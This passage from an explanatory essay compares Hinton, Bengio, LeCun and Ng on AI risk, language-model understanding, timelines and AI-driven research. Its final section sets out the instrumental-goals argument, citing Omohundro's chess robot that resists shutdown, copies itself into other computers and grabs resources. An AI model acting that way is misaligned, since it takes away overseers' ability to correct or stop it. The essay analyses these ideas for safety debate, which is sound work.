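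Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions without talking to each other. If so, their views were partly independent at first, which makes their agreement more informative, but they didn't stay independent for long. In his August account, Bengio adopted the argument about digital computers from a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May, and used it to explain why human-level AI would automatically lead to superhuman AI.

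### Bengio's grandchild

Near the end of the account, Bengio mentions his 20-month-old grandchild, who was often on his mind. He says he could not rationally reject the catastrophic possibilities, or ignore his empathy for the child and everyone else whose lives AI might damage. He also says that it was painful to think his life's work might be destructive, and that it is tempting to look for reassuring arguments.

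By 2025, Bengio was giving his grandchild a larger part in his account of why he changed his mind. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the arguments about AI safety from books and conversations but hadn't taken them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He said love, not fear, had made him change direction.

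The dates suggest that Bengio's conversion was not emotional, although someone who wanted to dismiss it could quote this as an admission that it was. A child who was 20 months old in August 2023 had been alive for most of a year before ChatGPT came out, and in that time Bengio's love for him had not made Russell's argument feel urgent. It became urgent once Bengio believed that human-level AI might arrive before the boy grew up. Even in the 2025 version, the fear of losing "10, 20 years" from now includes an estimate of when AI will become dangerous. His feelings may well explain why he rearranged his career when other researchers with similar timelines did not, but they can't explain why he came to expect human-level AI sooner.

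### How reliable the accounts are

Almost everything known about why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds comes from their own accounts, and people are often wrong about the causes of their decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

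Hinton holds a similar view of memory. He told Rothman that there is no clear boundary in people's minds between making something up and telling the truth. His example was John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who testified about White House conversations before he knew they had been taped. Dean mixed up who had said what but was right about the gist.

Hinton and Bengio have also each given varying accounts of why they changed their minds. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that Hinton began to think differently after seeing how much AI had developed in the previous five years. Hamilton quotes him as saying that he "suddenly" switched his views, and in 2024 he attributed the change mostly to his work on analog hardware. Fortune reports that he told The New York Times he regretted his life's work, but six months later Rothman found that he didn't.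 Bengio told TIME that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, but in his August account he said he first looked for its mistakes.

The accounts are still useful. Five years of progress could easily have prepared Hinton for a sudden change of mind, and Bengio's visceral reaction could have come a few weeks after his search for mistakes. Both men have said consistently since 2023 that they used to expect human-level AI much later. But their rankings of what changed their minds are less trustworthy than their memory of what they believed, because people tend to build a story around one turning point.

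Hinton's change of mind is better documented than Bengio's. His remarks in 2015 show that he already doubted whether people could control a more intelligent machine, so that argument can't be what changed his mind in 2023. He revised his view of how good digital networks were compared with brains and how soon they would overtake people. New evidence from the chatbots contributed to this, and so did the greater weight he gave to the long-known fact that copies of a network can share what they learn. He decided to speak out within months.

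Most plausibly, Bengio had already accepted the argument but began to act on it only when he changed his mind about how soon advanced AI would arrive. His public record is compatible with this. He knew the argument by the 2019 Facebook debate, and his policy work in those years, such as the 2018 Montreal Declaration, focused on responsible development rather than a pause. But for what he privately believed about timelines before ChatGPT, we rely mainly on his own account.

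Both men based their new dates on taking the chatbots' performance as a sign of real ability. Hinton told Thompson that a main difference between him and LeCun was that he thought the systems were already intelligent, while LeCun thought they were less intelligent than a cat.

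## Whether language models understand what they say

Hinton's belief that chatbots are already intelligent goes back to a theory of meaning that he tested in 1985 on a network with about 1,000 weights. LeCun thinks that text leaves out most of what an intelligent system needs to know, and so that a model that learns mainly from text can't become very intelligent, however fluently it writes.

### Hinton's family-tree network

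Hinton started from two theories of what a word means. In one, the meaning of "tiger" is a set of features, such as large, feline and carnivorous. In the other, it is how the word relates to other words. *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports Hinton's view that the two theories only appear incompatible. A network can learn features for each word by trying to predict which words go together.

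Hinton demonstrated this in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) with two invented families of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Each fact about them had three terms, such as "Colin, has-aunt, Margaret," and the network had to supply the third term from the first two. Each name was a separate input, with nothing to indicate the person's age, sex or nationality.

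The network had to represent each person with only six units, and each of the 12 relationships with another six. A middle layer combined the two representations, and the last layer activated the names that answered the question. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times and adjusting the weights after each pass.

Six units were too few for each of the 24 people to have their own. When Hinton examined the trained weights, he found that one unit separated the English from the Italians, another tracked the person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network any of these categories. None of the six units represented the person's sex, probably because it didn't help, since an aunt is a woman whether she is the aunt of a boy or a girl.

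The features interact to produce answers. Roughly, Colin's features identify him as English and in the youngest generation, and "has-aunt" limits the answer to women one generation above him, so very few candidates remain.

Hinton trained the network twice, starting from different random weights, and tested it each time on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Direct associations between names would have given bad answers, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer during training.

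Hinton uses the same point against people who call language models autocomplete. Older autocomplete programs suggested "chips" after "fish and" because they had counted how often the phrase occurred. A language model converts the words into features and uses the interactions between those features to predict the features of the next word, and Hinton said in 2024 that this is understanding.

Eight test answers are a small sample. In cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, a modern reconstruction with some changes to the training method, the network learned similar features but averaged only 1.9 correct answers out of four over ten runs. The experiment is better evidence that prediction can produce meaningful features than that a network will use them reliably.

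In 1986 Hinton was also more careful about the word "understanding" than he was later. He pointed out that one could describe a unit by the set of people who activated it, to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understood what "old" meant. By 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he was calling large language models the best available model of how people understand language. He had seen far more capable networks by then, but his theory of how they work was much the same.

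The theory doesn't settle whether features good enough for prediction amount to meaning. The family-tree network could group 12 labels as English without any connection to England or to a living person. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" partly because the models learn from words without access to what the words refer to. In MIT CSAIL's *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton calls this a "crazy idea." LeCun, whose position is between theirs, has granted that language models have some understanding but considers it superficial.

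### LeCun's objections

LeCun's first objection is about quantity. In March 2024 he compared the text used to train a large model with what a four-year-old has seen. He assumed 10 trillion tokens of text at two bytes each. For the child, he assumed 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibers, each carrying about 10 bytes per second:

$$\text{text: } 10^{13} \times 2 = 2 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

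$$\text{vision: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

By this count, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model, although a person would need over 100,000 years to read the text the model was trained on.

The ratio is not very stable. LeCun later used one byte per second for each nerve fiber and a larger training set, which puts both totals at about $10^{14}$ bytes. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, while text condenses a great deal of experience. LeCun answers that redundancy is useful, because a system can only learn to predict what has some regularity. A bigger problem for his comparison is that developers now train leading models on images and video as well as text. Hinton expected this to help. He said in October 2023 that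 models could learn "much faster if they manipulated the physical world," according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. He and LeCun therefore agree that physical experience would help, but differ on how much a system can understand without it.

LeCun also objects to how language models produce answers. A model does about the same amount of calculation for every token, whether the question is easy or hard, and it commits to one token at a time without first predicting where the whole answer will lead. People plan by imagining the results of different actions. To do this they need a world model, an internal representation that lets them predict what will happen, and LeCun thinks language models have at best a crude one.

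### Whether errors accumulate

In 2023 LeCun argued that language models were "doomed" because their errors accumulate. Suppose each word has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and nothing can correct them, an answer of $n$ words stays correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With one error per 1,000 words and an answer 1,000 words long, this gives $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. At 10,000 words it is 0.0045%.

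This was a reasonable worry about the models of the time. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports measurements of errors accumulating in text from language models, and suggests that this accumulation may explain why GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, tended to repeat itself. But LeCun's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes in its analysis of long outputs that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

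The effect of dropping it is easy to calculate. Suppose that at each word, an answer that has gone wrong has a probability $r$ of getting back on track. The probability that it is correct after $n$ words is then

$$P_n = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}(1-r-e)^n$$

If $r$ is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If $r$ is even 1% (an invented figure), the probability stops falling at about 91%.

| Length of answer | No correction | 1% chance of correction at each word |
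|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 words | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 words | 0.0045% | 91% |

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) agrees with LeCun that language models can't correct themselves, because they can't roll back an early error. An ordinary language model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong and try another one.

Reasoning models do this routinely. Developers train these language models to write out long working before they answer, usually by rewarding correct final answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that one of its models had improved from 15.6% to 71% on a mathematics competition during such training, and that its answers had grown much longer. The extra writing also partly removes LeCun's objection about fixed calculation, because a model can do more calculation on a harder problem by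 writing more tokens.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the formula differently. From other researchers' studies, they estimate that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they argue that an answer's correctness depends mainly on these. This alone doesn't make long answers more reliable. If 90 key words in a 1,000-word answer account for all the expected errors, each has an error rate of about 1.1%, and the chance of getting them all right is still 37%. The predicted improvement comes from a further hypothesis, that the number of key words grows more slowly than the length of the answer. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model together.

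The independent-error argument therefore does not prove that language models are doomed. It does point to a real requirement, since a model has to notice its mistakes to correct them. Mistakes are easier to notice in mathematics, where a false step often leads to a contradiction, than in a forecast or a medical opinion.

### JEPA, LeCun's alternative

LeCun set out his alternative in 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It centers on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of network that learns to predict an abstract summary of what happens next.

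Suppose $x$ is a few seconds of video and $y$ is what follows. One network, the encoder, converts $x$ into a list of numbers, $s_x$. A second encoder converts $y$ into $s_y$. A third network, the predictor, takes $s_x$ and, in versions that learn about actions, the action $a$ taken in between. It then guesses $s_y$. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the difference:

$$\text{error} = \lVert \text{Predictor}(s_x, a) - s_y \rVert^2$$

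The predictor never has to reproduce the pixels of $y$, so the encoders can leave out details that nobody could predict. In a video of a car on a tree-lined road, they can keep the car's position and speed and leave out how each leaf moves. A model that had to predict every leaf's movement would waste much of its capacity.

The encoders could also leave out everything by always giving the same list of numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, instead of training it directly to reduce the error. Another is to add a penalty when the summaries vary too little from one video to another.

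To plan, the system starts from a summary of the current scene and uses the predictor to test many sequences of actions. It scores each predicted result by its distance from the goal, takes the first action in the best sequence, observes what happened and plans again. LeCun thinks this design would also make AI easier to control.

Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2, which it released in June 2025. Its researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The model could plan movements for arms in laboratories it had not seen, and succeeded in 65 to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. This shows that the method can work with very little robot data. But moving objects on a table is still far from the general intelligence that LeCun expects the method to lead to, and JEPA's success doesn't show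 that language models can't get there.

### The Othello experiment

Ng, who shares LeCun's low estimate of the danger, disagrees with him about understanding. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, a 2023 letter in his newsletter, he writes that the question is philosophical because no agreed scientific test can distinguish real understanding from its appearance. He still thinks language models understand the world "to some extent," because they build sufficiently complex models of it.

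His main evidence comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a small GPT-type network on records of 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The network's vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The games consisted of random legal moves, and the training data did not include the rules or any description of the board.

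After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93%. Memorization can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and it still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by training a probe, a small second network that takes the first network's internal numbers and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. At best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong when they applied it to an untrained network.

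A probe might find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed color. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, which suggests that it had been using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

Their first probes had to be fairly complicated. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a much simpler probe works if it looks for the current player's discs and the opponent's, instead of black and white discs. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found the board in seven language models, with up to 99% accuracy.

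Ng thinks the original Othello experiment convincingly shows that a network can build a world model, and he has "little doubt" that models trained on human text do so too. The first claim is well supported, but the second is a larger step than he admits. A list of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, while a description of a kitchen leaves out nearly everything in it. LeCun's whole complaint is about what text omits, and the experiment can't address that. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* explains the result by describing a crow that has learned Othello by listening to people play, and its author declines to say whether the crow "understands" what it hears.

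LeCun's side has experimental support too. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted them accurately, even in systems it had not encountered. They then trained it a little more, on the forces acting on the planets. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have picked up his law of gravity easily, since that law had generated all the orbits. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law, which changed with the sample of data.

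Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When their models had to learn new tasks, they generalized based more on which moves were legal than on the board itself. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a network can represent the position of every disc and still use narrower rules when it has to learn something new. These networks were small and trained on a narrow range of data, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to the largest models. Still, it weakens the inference from accurate prediction to understanding, on which Hinton relies heavily.

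### Predictions about what models could not do

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that anyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. He believed that no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even if it was a "GPT-5000." Within about a year, users showed that ChatGPT could say what would happen to the object. The interview may have ended up in later training data, but the models could also handle versions with different objects. LeCun was wrong about the example, so he was probably also wrong about how much physical knowledge a model can learn from text.

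In March 2023 LeCun posed a harder puzzle. Seven gears stand in a ring, each meshed with its two neighbors. If someone turns the third gear clockwise, which way does the seventh turn? None of them can move, because neighboring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible around a ring with an odd number of gears. GPT-4 got this wrong for some users and right for others who worded the prompt differently. That was better evidence for his view, since someone who could picture the gears wouldn't need a better prompt.

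Later results have been much less favorable to him and are hard to reconcile with the argument that long chains of reasoning must fail. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. That month, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions from the institute Epoch AI. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

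ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to a world model. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by acting and then plan how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. In both cases, a system built around a language model learned the rules of many new environments. The gap between the scores shows that part of the success depends on the surrounding software, and the games are far simpler than a real kitchen.

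LeCun replied in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. 박 also reports him saying that AI that relies on learned information doesn't sufficiently understand the real world. He wants robots that can predict the results of their actions well enough to do things they weren't trained to do.

The exception for mathematics and programming is reasonable, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, and developers can use the result to train the model. But it is a large exception, since LeCun's arguments in 2022 and 2023 applied to reasoning in general, and they now leave out two of its most demanding kinds. His claim about the physical world has held up better, and models' excellent mathematics is little evidence against it. At Davos in January 2025, he also predicted that within five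 years nobody "in their right mind" would use present-style language models as the central component of an AI system, and that deadline hasn't passed yet.

### Bengio's answer, and how the four divide

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio grants that AI lacks "true" intelligence if that means thinking the way people do. But he calls this point a distraction in a discussion of catastrophic risk, where the important question is what a system can achieve. A program could break into a bank's computers, for example, whether or not it understands what money is.

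LeCun's objections still matter, because if a lack of world models keeps AI from planning well, it also limits what AI can achieve. Bengio agreed in 2024 that dialogue systems did not reason or plan as well as people, but he pointed out that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, already planned better than people within that game. He thought the missing breakthrough might be to combine AlphaGo's planning with GPT-4's knowledge.

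Hinton, unlike LeCun, believes that language models understand what they say, but this belief doesn't separate the researchers who became worried about extinction from those who didn't. Ng reports that he and Hinton agreed on it when they talked in 2023, yet Ng did not become worried. Bengio did, though he set the question aside and shared some of LeCun's doubts about what the models could do.

Even between Hinton and LeCun, the disagreement about understanding now matters less for the risk than it did in 2023. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, the two fields that LeCun exempts from his criticism, and breaking into computers is also software work. Bengio argues that AI could become dangerous without matching every human ability if it matched the best people at AI research. Even if LeCun is right that language models barely understand the physical world, that would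 not rule out the danger Bengio describes.

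## How soon human-level AI will come, and how suddenly

Arguments about AI "timelines" often mix up when human-level AI will arrive, whether present methods can produce it, and whether the final progress toward it will be gradual or sudden. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, but he could still expect human-level AI within ten years because he is building an alternative he thinks will work better.

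### The skeptics' dates

Ng made his best-known remark on the subject in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview, where he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might become serious problems in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on them yet. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference, and he used it again in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

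Ng's remark was about evil or sentient machines, so it doesn't give a date for human-level AI. When the Splinter interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng said only that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas." His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. He was partly right. A new idea, attention, did greatly improve translation, but Bengio's group had already published it in 2014.

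Ng was more specific in his April 2023 broadcast with LeCun. He hoped for another 30 or 50 years of exciting progress, after which "maybe we'll have some sort of AGI." In January 2026 he proposed a test for AGI that requires a computer to do several days of a skilled professional's work as well as the professional. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* describes an August 2026 debate at which Hinton gave a date and Ng argued that people were overstating the dangers.

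LeCun has given more dates, and they vary. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 forum thread, a commenter paraphrased him as saying in a video that human-level AI was not near but that there would be important issues when it was. In the 2023 broadcast he said there was "no question" that AI would equal or surpass people within the next few decades. He told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that it would take at least a decade and probably much longer, but by October he was talking about years, or perhaps a decade.

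On a panel in November 2025, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all answered a question about when human-level AI would come. The Singju Post's transcript seems to swap Bengio's and LeCun's names in this passage. In the answer under Bengio's name, the speaker says that human-level AI is "not going to be an event," which LeCun had told Fridman in almost the same words, and that it needs a new paradigm. The answer under LeCun's name is about AI doing AI research, which is Bengio's usual argument. If the names are swapped, LeCun expected significant progress towards a new paradigm in five to ten years, and human-level AI some time after that.

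His 2026 remarks are less precise. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when asked in February whether superintelligence was coming soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime. In June he ruled out "a country of geniuses in a data center next year," according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

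| | Estimate | What he was dating |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2015, in Splinter | "Maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands" | AI that might turn evil |
| Ng, 2017, in the Stanford Graduate School of Business article | Hundreds or thousands of years, if ever | Sentient AI |
| Ng, April 2023 | 30 or 50 years, and then "maybe" | "Some sort of AGI" |
| LeCun, April 2023 | "The next few decades" | AI that equals or surpasses people wherever people are intelligent |
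| LeCun, March 2024 | At least a decade, probably much longer | Human-level AI |
| LeCun, October 2024 | Years, perhaps a decade | Human-level AI |
| LeCun, November 2025, if The Singju Post swapped the names | 5 to 10 years for significant progress, then longer | A new paradigm, then human-level AI |
| LeCun, February 2026, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Possibly not in his lifetime | Superintelligence |
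| LeCun, June 2026, in Observer | Not "next year" | "A country of geniuses in a data center" |

Some of the variation in LeCun's estimates comes from their referring to different milestones. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks people are specialists who only seem general to themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. But even his estimates for human-level AI range from a few years to a few decades, with no obvious trend.

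### Whether dates explain the split

In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), Bengio said he fully agreed with LeCun that human-level AI might be "a few years to a few decades" away. LeCun's own statements from 2023 and 2024 cover about the same range, and Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years falls within it.

Two people can give the same range of dates and still disagree about which part of it is likely. Bengio put 90% on the years before 2043, and LeCun probably put much less. But even a large difference in timing would not explain the gap between their estimates of the danger. Bengio's 20% is at least 2,000 times LeCun's figure of below 0.01%. If Bengio were certain that human-level AI would arrive in the relevant period and LeCun gave it only a 10% chance, that would account for a factor of 10, leaving a factor of at least 200 to be explained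 by the other steps.

Ng's forecast of when AGI will arrive explains even less of his estimate. He put the chance of extinction at one in 10 million over a century, and under his 2023 forecast AGI might exist for more than half of that time. Even if he gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving within the century, his estimate would imply a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if it did arrive.

Later dates can also lower the other probabilities, because people would have more time to learn how to control the machines. LeCun made a version of this argument in the broadcast when he asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that didn't exist. Bengio answers such arguments by saying that laws and treaties can take decades to put in place, and that nobody knows how much time there is. Extra time could explain some of the remaining factor of 200, but only if LeCun thought control would be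 very unlikely without it, and nothing he has said suggests that he does.

The expected date of human-level AI mattered more to the 2023 argument about what to do. Ng said that if AGI was 50 years away, it was hard to see how a six-month pause would help with the other 49 and a half. Expecting human-level AI sooner also explains much of why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. LeCun and Ng didn't share their older doubts about whether AI could be controlled, so an earlier date would have worried them much less.

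### Gradual or sudden progress

LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive in stages. He wrote in 2023 that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs first. In Seoul in October 2026, according to 박, he said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. If he is right, engineers will find the faults in weak systems before anyone builds a strong one. In the 2023 broadcast, he compared this with cars, which at first lacked good brakes and seat belts.

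The animal comparison only weakly supports this. LeCun still says that no robot can do what a cat can, yet language models do research-level mathematics. In the broadcast he mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier for machines than clearing a dinner table. If AI acquires abilities in a different order from animals, it could become superhuman at programming before it can move around as well as a cat, and people waiting for cat-level AI as a warning might wait too long.

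Bengio thinks progress could speed up abruptly once AI matches the best people at AI research. A company that had trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, which would multiply the research workforce at once. The copies could then help build a better system. He thinks going from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only months. He also expects such a system to speed up robotics, so a lack of physical skill at the start might not hold AI back for long.

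The argument depends on whether discoveries get harder faster than the researchers get better. Suppose that AI improves in equal steps. Each step makes the AI researchers $s$ times as productive, but the next step takes $d$ times as much work. If the first step takes a time $T$, step $n$ takes

$$T_n = T \left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^{n-1}$$

With $s = 2$, $d = 1.5$ and a first step of 12 months (all invented numbers), the next steps take 9 months and then about 7. The steps get shorter so quickly that the total time never exceeds four years, although physical limits would eventually stop the process. With $d = 3$, the next steps take 18 months and then 27, so progress slows even though the researchers keep improving.

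Bengio's argument shows that the workforce could grow enormously, but it doesn't show that $d$ is smaller than $s$. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and copying the researchers doesn't produce more chips. So a large initial jump followed by slower progress is also possible.

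### AI research by AI in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were using AI for a large part of their own research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading, so the 26% figure may not be exact.

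OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern," which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. They also had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

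In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to what Bengio has in mind. They gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but they suggest that agents were still better at carrying out research than at judging its quality.

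If AI had started a self-sustaining acceleration, overall progress should be getting faster. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, also argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's models had stopped improving on a test made from the company's real research tasks. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that month that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, "is starting to happen across the industry."

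Both can be right, because automating part of a job speeds up the whole job by surprisingly little. If AI does a share $p$ of the job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes $1/(1-p)$ times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Real research is messier than this, and Claude's 26% isn't instant or fully automatic. But the pattern means steady progress in 2026 is weak evidence against Bengio, because he and LeCun would both expect a modest effect while people still do much of the research. They would disagree about what happens when people do almost none of it.

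LeCun's gradualism has described overall progress well so far, but individual abilities can improve abruptly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months. Engineers who relied on seeing a dangerous ability in a weak form first would sometimes have only a few months to react.

### Current forecasts

Hinton's predicted dates have moved slightly closer since 2023. On the 2025 panel, he said AI would "fairly definitely" win any debate with a person within 20 years. According to The Current, in August 2026 he expected AI to be smarter than people at everything in "the next few to 20 years," and added "probably less."

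On the panel, Bengio based his answer on a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. He said that if the trend continued, AI would reach roughly the level of an employee in about five years, but he warned that the trend covered only one category of engineering tasks. Attributing this answer to Bengio again assumes that The Singju Post swapped the names.

METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours in August 2025. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, they would grow about 380-fold in five years, which would take GPT-5's horizon to about eight months of full-time work. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*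 (April 2026), and at that rate the same growth would take about three years. But METR says its tests are unreliable above 16 hours, and leading models had reached that level by spring 2026, so these tests can't show whether the trend is continuing.

Forecasts vary widely. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI in five to ten years. By October he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He also admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

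The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The median forecast was 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting events. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The paper's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

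Ng's estimate of 30 to 50 years, counted from 2023, gives a range of 2053 to 2073, which is later than even the institute's medians. LeCun's estimate of a few decades fits those medians well, while Hinton's and Bengio's ranges end before them. However, the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The fast progress of 2025 and 2026 is evidence for earlier dates, and it counts most against Ng's forecast. It doesn't yet confirm Hinton's or Bengio's, because the ranges they gave in 2023 only begin in 2028. LeCun's range is wide enough to include nearly any outcome.

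LeCun's claim about methods is also becoming harder to test. In January he told Fortune that training language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, but in June he made a weaker claim, telling the VivaTech audience that better language models were "kind of a slow way." On the 2025 panel, Bengio said people should stop calling the systems language models, since developers now train them further to act as agents. If a descendant of GPT-6 reached human level after training on video and robot data, LeCun could say text had not been enough, and his opponents could say a language model had done it.

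Even if LeCun came to expect human-level AI soon, he might not change his mind about the danger. In the 2023 broadcast, he said it was very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent systems but not smart enough to give them good objectives.

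## Whether AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours

In that remark, LeCun assumes that a superintelligent system would be dangerous only if someone gave it a bad objective. Other researchers have argued that a system with a harmless objective could also be dangerous, because a machine that is good at reaching its goal has reason to stay switched on and gain control over its surroundings.

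### The argument from instrumental goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took special precautions, he wrote, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of other people's safety. Nick Bostrom put the argument into a more general form in 2012. It has four steps:

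1. An AI system pursues a goal, meaning that it picks the actions it predicts will best achieve that goal.
2. Staying switched on and gaining control help with almost any goal.
3. A capable enough system will work this out.
4. So it will resist shutdown and try to gain control, unless something prevents it.

In this section, a system can have a goal without having feelings. A chess program, for example, has a goal because it picks moves that lead to winning positions.

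The claim about "almost any goal" rests partly on counting. Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or stay on and choose among nine outcomes. If we assign values to all ten outcomes at random, being off has the highest value only a tenth of the time. Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. But developers select systems that do what customers ask rather than picking goals at random, so the share of possible goals that favor staying on doesn't measure how likely a real system is to have one.

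### LeCun and Zador's reply

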